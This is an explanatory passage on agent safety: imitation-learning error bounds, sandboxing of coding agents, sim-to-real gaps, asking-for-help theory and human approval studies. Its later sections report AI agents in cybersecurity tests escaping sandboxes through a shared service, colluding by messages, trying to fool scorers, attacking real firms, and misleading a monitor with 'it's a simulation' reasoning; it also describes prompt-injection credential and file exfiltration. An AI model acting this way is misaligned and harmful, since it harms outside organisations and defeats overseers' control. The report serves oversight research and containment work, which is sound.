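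In another simulation, two aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The researchers learned one barrier function from an automatic controller and another from people steering the aircraft in a web-based simulator. For every starting position tested, both functions kept the aircraft apart. However, the unsafe examples came from states where the aircraft were within 0.55 units of each other. The designers had therefore specified where the danger was, and the demonstrations mainly showed how to steer away from it.

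Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows for errors in the model and the measurements, if designers can bound them, and includes a test on camera images in a driving simulator. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines barrier functions with a technique for inferring the limits an expert was respecting. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) addresses imitation from observation, where the learner sees what happened but not the expert's commands, which Robey and colleagues' third condition requires.

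### Why copying the expert is not enough

A simpler approach, *behaviour cloning*, is to train a model to predict the expert's command in each recorded state and then let the model take control. The model makes small mistakes, which can lead to states that the expert never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

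Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let p_t be the chance that the copy disagrees with the expert at step t, measured in states the expert reaches. If the average of these chances is ε, they add up to Tε. Until its first mistake, the copy passes through the same states as the expert would, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most p_t. In the worst case, it then pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps and never more than T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

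Σ p_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ p_t = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.1, a hundred times less. The agent reaches the bound of 10 when all its mistakes fall on the first step, so that a tenth of runs go wrong immediately and never recover. With mistakes spread evenly over the run, the figure is about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

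One bad step may be enough to violate a safety constraint, so the share of runs containing a mistake matters more than the number of bad steps. That share can be as high as Tε, or 10% in this example, even though the copy is right on 99.9% of steps.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

The copy needs examples from the states it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to provide them in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a copy on ordinary demonstrations. The copy then does the task, and the expert gives the correct command for each state the copy reaches. DAgger adds these commands to the data, trains a new copy on everything collected so far and repeats the process.

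Let u be the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the copy controls the first part of a run and the expert controls the rest, giving the copy one more step adds at most u times its chance of a mistake at that step. Over all T steps, the added cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states the copy reaches. If the expert can undo any mistake by adding at most 5 to the total cost, u is 5 and the example's bound falls from 10 to 0.5. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant and requires more rounds of training for longer tasks. If one wrong command can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

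Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free. Players trained with DAgger and similar methods learned how to get free.

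The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, so the early versions could fall any number of times. A physical robot following the same procedure might have to leave its starting region to collect the missing examples. DAgger can reduce this risk by letting the expert control some of the steps, with a smaller share each round. Alternatively, an operator can watch the robot and take over when a run is going wrong.

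When an operator takes over from the robot, the takeover shows how to recover and marks a state the operator considered too risky. The mark is imprecise because people react late and sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The lack of a takeover is even weaker evidence that a state is safe, since the operator may not have noticed the danger. Each round of training also changes the robot's behaviour, so the robot may reach states that earlier takeovers didn't cover.

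### Does every long task multiply errors?

Researchers have since argued over how far the εT² bound applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure errors by the whole run instead of the step. Let ρ be the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and R the range of the total reward. The copy then loses at most Rρ. Foster and colleagues prove that a common training objective, the logarithmic loss, can keep ρ small however long the task is. This objective penalises the copy for giving low probability to what the expert actually did, and developers also use it to train language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in reward is at most

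8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Take a task that simply succeeds or fails, so that R = 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the copy's failure rate exceeds the expert's by at most about 8.5 percentage points, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

This is compatible with the older bound. For a fixed error rate per step, ρ can grow with the task length T, and the loss then grows with T². Foster and colleagues show that the right training can stop ρ from growing. If every step carries its own reward, R still grows with T, but the loss then grows only in proportion to T.

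Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the candidate policies include the expert's, and that the learner doesn't need a separate rule for each step. If the expert acts partly at random and every step is rewarded, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the task's length. Under the result's assumptions, online correction such as DAgger doesn't help in general, though it can in particular problems.

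A robot can copy an expert's choice between two buttons exactly, but its copy of a steering angle is nearly always slightly off. It then departs from the expert in practically every run, so ρ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step would be nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

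This can happen even in machines that seem to tolerate errors. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which disturbances die out whether the expert is in control or no commands are sent. Their proof uses two such machines, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which machine it has. Copying the expert well on one machine would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would keep both stable, but it wouldn't reproduce the expert's behaviour. In a simulation of a system like this, sending no commands ended up with smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

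The theorem covers learners that have only demonstrations and produce smooth, deterministic policies, with at most a fixed amount of random noise added. It does not always apply to more complex policies. In the simulation, errors grew less with diffusion policies, which generate commands from random noise, and even less when the policy committed to several commands at a time. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the machine itself is unstable, however, in some cases no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors.

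Exponential growth is a worst case, and many tasks won't show it. Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous commands, and the gap between the copy and the expert did not widen as the task grew longer. Their theory fits a coding agent better than a robot, since a language model chooses from a fixed list of text fragments. But programmers don't always fix the same bug in the same way, so the theory's assumption of a predictable expert is doubtful for coding too.

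### Where danger begins

Even a perfect copy would not show how far the safe region extends. Suppose a driver takes the same path in two worlds, but the cliff edge is one metre from the path in the first and ten metres away in the second. The recordings of the path would be identical. A rule that trusts everything within two metres of the path would be safe in the second world, but in the first it would let the agent drive off the cliff. More recordings of the same path would not show which world the agent is in.

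Failures would help, but while they are easy to produce in a simulation, on a real machine they may cause damage or require an operator ready to intervene. Designers who can't collect failures can ask for more informative successes. Robey and colleagues recommend that experts show how to move away from the unsafe region. Together with the kart experiment and the benefit of spread-out data, this suggests recording recoveries from many awkward positions rather than repeating the same clean demonstration fifty times.

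A successful run can also include a state that was never safe. Suppose a shortcut past an obstacle fails one time in twenty. SAVED adds the states of successful runs to its safe set, so the shortcut has a 95% chance of being added the first time the robot tries it. The same problem arises when a demonstrator succeeds by luck. A skilled demonstrator can also mislead, by recovering from positions that the learner can't handle. SAVED partly allows for this by removing old states from the safe set, since an updated policy may no longer be able to complete the task from them.

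### Permissions from recorded behaviour

Software engineers can also derive permissions from recordings. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik et al., 2016) describes Boxmate, a system for Android apps. A test generator operates an app automatically while Boxmate records which sensitive resources the app uses, such as contacts or location. Boxmate then blocks access to any sensitive resource the app did not use during the tests. It needed less than an hour per app, and users had to confirm few or no requests when they used common features.

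In the talk *Mining Sandboxes*, Zeller (2015) pointed out the usual weakness of testing, which is that unobserved behaviour may still occur. A mined sandbox denies access by default, so poor testing mostly causes it to block legitimate actions. If a legitimate feature appears in 1% of sessions, a recording of 100 sessions has about a 37% chance of missing it.

The sandbox can still permit harmful actions. If the app was already malicious during the recording, the sandbox will allow the malicious requests it made then. An attacker can also misuse permitted actions, for example by sending a contact list over a network connection that the app normally needs. The original evaluation used only harmless apps, so it did not measure how well the sandbox would stop malware. Le, Bao and colleagues pursued more complete sandboxes in *Towards Mining Comprehensive Android Sandboxes*.

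Recordings of a coding agent are harder to generalise from than recordings of an app. An app runs the same code until someone updates it, whereas a coding agent's commands depend on the request and on whatever text it reads while working. A month of recorded bug fixes may therefore be little help in predicting which commands the agent will run in its first database migration. A rule based on the record can also be too narrow or too broad. If the record contains thirty ordinary uploads to a working branch, a rule that permits only those exact commands will block uploads to the next branch. A rule that permits every command beginning with `git push` also allows the agent to overwrite the main branch.

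Designers can use a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, to predict how often a rule based on exact commands would interrupt the agent. The chance that the next command will be new is roughly the number of commands seen exactly once divided by the total number recorded. If an agent ran 1,000 commands and 40 of them occurred only once, about 4% of its next commands should be new, as long as the work stays similar.

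Recordings are safest when used to remove permissions. The GitHub assistant described earlier had about 40 tools and needed two of them to summarise issues. If a month of recordings shows it using only those two, removing the rest gives it no new power, and the worst outcome is a blocked task. Using recordings to grant new permissions is riskier, because a harmless run shows only that the action did no visible harm that time. The record should also show which actions occurred together in a session, because a list of individual permissions would allow combinations that nobody has observed.

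## What does safe behaviour in a sandbox prove about the world outside?

Recordings exist only for work that somebody was already willing to allow. A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, so the agent can try actions that nobody has recorded. Designers use sandboxes for two purposes, and each gives a different reason to trust an action.

A sandbox can serve as a container or as a test bed. When used as a container, it makes actions acceptable because their effects can't spread. If a coding agent works on a throwaway copy of a project with no network connection, it may run any delete command, and nobody has to judge the commands as long as the boundary holds. When used as a test bed, a sandbox produces evidence about how the agent would behave elsewhere, but that evidence is only as good as the sandbox's resemblance to the world outside.

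If an agent runs a thousand commands in a sealed container and no harm follows, the lack of harm is no evidence about the agent, because a perfect container would give the same result for a reckless one. To learn about the agent, testers have to look at what it tried to do and work out what would have happened outside the container.

### Limits on files and networks

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code can both have the operating system confine the agent's commands on a user's computer. The operating system refuses a forbidden write or connection while the command is running, so the limit also covers any script or program that the command starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the Claude Code documentation from Anthropic give these defaults:

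| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Yes | No, the user has to turn it on |
| Where can commands write? | The current folder and temporary folders | The current folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Can commands use the network? | Not without approval or a change of settings | Only to reach domains that the user or the reviewer model has allowed |

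Codex also keeps its own settings folder and the project's git records read-only, although both are inside the current folder. Protecting the git records preserves the history people would use to undo a bad edit. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer model checks only actions that need approval, such as requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Everything the sandbox permits is therefore part of the starting region.

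Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but the agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, the sandbox can't start, and by default Claude Code then runs commands unsandboxed.

A sandbox's file limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, points out that an agent with open network access could send out any private key it can read. An agent that can write anywhere could gain network access by changing files that programs outside the sandbox rely on. With both limits in place, Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts. Anthropic calls this reduction safe, but the post doesn't report how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox.

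Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an exercise that provides better evidence for containers. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the leak regardless of how the model responded to the prompt.

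### Environments to throw away

Some products run the agent's code in an environment that lasts for one session. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers that can't access the user's files. Wrecking the container does little harm, but the agent also can't do work that depends on those files.

During setup, Codex's cloud version lets the container install software using the network and any passwords the user has supplied for that purpose. Before the agent starts, it removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the container from the internet. Keeping a password out of the agent's environment is safer than trying to limit what the agent does with it.

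Deleting a sandbox does not undo damage to anything real connected to it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses a folder of real files for the agent to work on, and the agent can damage those files even if the virtual machine works perfectly. Anthropic therefore offers read-only access and a mode that permits edits but not deletions.

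### What isolation costs

A coding agent may need to download a package halfway through a task, query a live database or publish a release. Anthropic acknowledges that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Codex's cloud arrangement works well if the setup phase installs everything the job requires. If the agent finds later that a package is missing, someone has to change the setup or open the network.

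Organisations usually compromise with a list of permitted destinations. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy that allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But an agent allowed to contact a domain can use everything that domain offers. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers to function, and those servers also accepted file uploads. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's files to somebody else's account there. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now checks which session a request belongs to as well as where it is going.

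Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for it. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### The gap between simulated and real robots

Robot researchers have measured how well a test bed predicts the real world by running the same controller on the same task in a simulator and on a physical robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tasks such as moving objects and putting them in bins, reports that every controller succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired trials had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the controller. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10.

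One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. The researchers had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulation. They conclude that simulated success rates are an upper bound on real ones, but that comparisons between controllers carry over to the real world.

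Other simulators underestimate real-world success. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two real tasks in simulation, and simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success in all but one case. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports larger gaps on a dish-stacking task. Two controllers succeeded every time on the real robot but scored 34% and 64% in simulation, and a third scored 40% on the real robot and zero in simulation. A simulated success rate can therefore be treated as an upper bound on real success only if someone has checked that the simulator is easier than the real task.

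Simulated and real scores correlated strongly despite these errors, at 0.88 on the dish-stacking task and at 0.98 and 0.99 on DREAM's two tasks. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if every simulated score is halved. A strong correlation helps a designer choose between controllers, but checking that a robot will hit someone less than once in ten thousand runs requires the actual rate.

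Simulation can make estimates from a small number of real trials more precise. Testers can run n real trials, repeat each one in simulation and use the differences to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated trials. At best, the result is as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials, where ρ is the correlation between the paired real and simulated outcomes. Twenty real trials can therefore give the precision of about 105 if ρ is 0.9, but only 22 if ρ is 0.3. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for the physical world, cites a low-correlation case in which simulated trials added no precision.

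The overview also describes how researchers at Google searched for unsafe behaviour in a simulator that generates video of what a robot would see, then reproduced some of what they found on the real robot. Simulators are good for this because a simulated failure gives testers something specific to check, and they can find it without breaking equipment. If testers find no failures, the robot may be safe, or the simulator may have left out whatever would have caused one.

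### Tests of language-model agents

A coding agent's test environment can differ from the real one in important ways. The test database may have no other programs depending on it, so deleting a table breaks nothing. If the only customers in it are called "Test User 1" and "Test User 2", the agent has good reason to treat their records as disposable. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent would be careful with real customers' records.

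The length and difficulty of the work also matter. Anthropic is adding audits with runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents working together, because its existing audits did not reproduce the conditions in which its models later caused harm.

Unlike a robot arm, a language model may also infer that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual, which would hide a problem, or behave worse because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. It could also reach that conclusion when the people and systems are real, as several models did in 2026.

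### Isolated tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test asked each agent to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes with no internet access.

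The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages. The service had its own internet connection and did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents used it to leave each other messages and found a way to reach the internet through it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for the evaluator METR, with help from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had been told to use couldn't be exploited. These agents wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

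The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report is better evidence about what the agents did than about why the containment failed. OpenAI concludes that capable agents can now work around technical controls unless the safeguards are strong enough. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and promises more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring.

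The news prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic and the partner believed that Claude had no internet access, and Claude's prompts stated this, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

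Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had said they were in a simulation. In September, it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributing the models' behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also says it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed.

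Much of the evidence came from restarting the models partway through the original runs and slightly changing what they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when those signs were unmistakable.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It usually recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the restarted runs, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The original prompts had told the models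 that they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack.

An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, which looked encouraging in July. But when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

### What the repeat tests can predict

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations. In one, an impossible task tempted the model to act against outsiders on an imitation internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's output had described the situation as fake in some way.

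The model was right that its environment was simulated, and it might have behaved better with real people involved. But Mythos 5 had said much the same while it was on the real internet. Anthropic notes that models do much of their training in simulated environments, which may bias them towards assuming a simulation when unsure. If a model causes harm only when it believes nothing is real, it is safe only if it can reliably tell when its actions have real effects.

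The harm rates are hard to interpret. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and its imitation of human messages may have revealed that the scenario was simulated. A low rate can also mislead. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but that test was a simplified version of the original, in which hundreds of agents answered one another's messages. A model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring did attack, in 38% of runs.

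Researchers disagree about how much it would help to build better containers. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The disagreement arises partly because the incidents differed. Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, so a correct configuration would have been enough to prevent this. OpenAI's agents had to find a way through, and they tested the boundary harder than its designers had.

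Some tests have no such boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was relying on the model's conduct and whatever supervision it had.

### Checking the boundary

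Before trusting actions because they run in a sandbox, someone should test the sandbox by attempting forbidden actions from inside it. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run harmless test commands, including one that tries to create a file in the user's home folder. The agent has to run them because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. OpenAI provides a tool that runs a chosen command under Codex's restrictions.

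In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, trying to load a public web page from the test machine should have revealed the open internet connection. The same check would probably have given false reassurance at OpenAI, because the sandboxes there had no direct connection. For every service that the sandbox can reach, testers also have to know what it connects to, who else uses it and whether one user can leave something for another to find. They should list what the agent could do at each permitted destination, including uploading files.

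The agent must not be able to influence its controls. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe an agent that works on live cloud systems and would be useless if fully isolated. They assume it will eventually do the wrong thing and argue that it could bypass any control it can influence. Claude Code follows the same principle when it ignores project settings that would switch off the file limits.

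The boundary must also be in place before the agent reads anything untrusted. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code processed some of a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic also found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up well, but a network filter it had built itself failed. Reviewers with limited time should probably start with the custom parts.

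A boundary that passes every check may fail later. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a package service outage in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. Someone therefore needs to watch for unexpected connections and have the authority to stop the tests when one appears.

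Monitors should rely on records of what the agent did rather than on its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Finally, a designer should check whether permissions granted inside the sandbox also apply outside it. Suppose a user saves an allow rule for a command because the sandbox makes it harmless. If the command fails there, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, where the same rule lets it run without a permission prompt. Anyone who relies on the sandbox to make commands safe needs two Claude Code settings, one that prevents these retries and another that stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

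## Can human approval pick out the safe actions?

A coding agent eventually has to do something its sandbox forbids, such as publish a release. Designers often add an approval gate, which holds the action until a person allows it. At first, asking for approval is then the only safe action the agent has outside the sandbox. Theorists have proved that an agent can start this way, avoid irreversible mistakes and gradually need less help if whoever answers its requests is almost always right. Experiments suggest that people who approve agents' actions are often less reliable than that.

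### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation x at each of T steps. The agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is the product of these values.

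The agent never observes μ, because in real life people find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

To act without asking, the agent needs an extension rule. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

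|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

With L = 0.5, reusing an answer from a situation 0.01 away adds at most 0.005 to the risk of catastrophe. The rule resembles the smoothness assumption for the quadrotor's gains, except that it compares situations rather than actions.

This rule isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their example, situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is perfectly safe, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't show which action is safe in the next.

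Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess adds 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe on average, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

### Why the questions can become rare

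The agent does much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this family is simple in a technical sense (finite VC or Littlestone dimension). Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" are a simple family, since the agent only has to learn the distance, but a family that allows any pattern of answers is not simple. For some families, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an adversary can't pick each one to exploit the agent's ignorance.

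The algorithm then works roughly as follows:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to choose a proposed action.
2. It looks for an earlier situation, within a set distance, in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. If it finds one, it carries out the proposed action. On a few randomly chosen steps it also asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of any policy that predicted the wrong answer.

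The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor. The distance check limits how much risk each departure adds, because even a wrong action is one that the mentor chose in a similar situation. The total added risk is at most the number of departures times L times the distance.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall because a bounded space holds a limited number of unfamiliar situations. If the distance is 0.01 and the situations lie on a line of length 1, roughly a hundred well-spaced answers per action cover the line, regardless of the run's length. A longer run needs a smaller distance, because small risks have more time to accumulate, and more random checks, but the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of steps.

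The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't count the harm of steering into a worse situation than the mentor would have reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove this limitation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. If the first move leads to permanently high or low reward and the agent chooses wrongly, it loses reward on every later step. The authors prove that the agent's average shortfall per step still approaches zero, because an agent that rarely departs from the mentor in ways that matter ends up in nearly the same situations.

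The guarantee keeps questions rare only over long runs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a question is at most T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps in the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the limit is 10% for a run of 10,000 steps and 1% for 100 million. With ten dimensions, the run would need 10²² steps to bring the limit down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure similarity between situations perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that the mentor doesn't have to cover everything, which would combine questions with demonstrations.

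### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reached a similar result with a different method. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment might work and how an advisor might behave in it. When the agent is unsure, it lets the advisor act and watches. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if they never enter a *trap* (a state that permanently destroys value) and always have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

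The extension rule follows from these assumptions. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, an action can't lead into a trap if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. The agent takes such actions itself and delegates when it can't be sure.

Each delegation also tests the hypotheses. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the advisor would never take an action the agent wants to take. If the advisor takes it, the agent can drop that hypothesis. If the advisor keeps avoiding it, the hypotheses under which the advisor would take it lose probability. Because the number of hypotheses is finite, such disagreements eventually run out. Kosoy's bound on delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 16 times longer only doubles it. The bound grows faster with the number of hypotheses, and going from 10 to 100 hypotheses multiplies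 it by more than 30.

Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its advisor, who must be safe but need not be especially skilled. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different trigger, with the agent handing control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls too low.

### What the theorems ask of the mentor

An agent with zero regret is exactly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use AI for them. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap. In both models the mentor's behaviour is also fixed, so the mentor's five-hundredth answer is as good as the first.

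In experiments reported in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a learner gained nothing from the data of an expert who chose at random. Data from an adversarial expert could leave the learner worse off than no expert data would have, because it led the learner to a false belief about which world it was in.

An agent could also do without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining works only where doing nothing is harmless.

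Approval gates also differ from these models in who chooses the action. The mentor in the models chooses it, which requires looking at the situation, whereas a person at an approval gate sees an action that the agent has already chosen and only has to click "yes".

### How well people review actions

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

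Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed. Sending all 116 to a tester as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

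Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones, although the testers who saw 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

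One objection is that the testers had no files of their own to lose, while someone working on a company's live database has far more reason to read a delete command. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would do. Anthropic also designed the study, chose the comparison and sells the product that did better.

Usage data address part of the first objection. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% alone proves little, since a perfectly careful person would approve that many if 97% of prompts were harmless. The rejected plans are better evidence that users push back on some requests. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

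Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Also, a model graded the sessions.

The gap between human approval and automated review was much smaller in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven, while an automated review let through about 46%. People may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers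 because the prompts were few and described familiar matters such as spending money or sending a message. The harm was also different, since an action can exceed a request without being dangerous.

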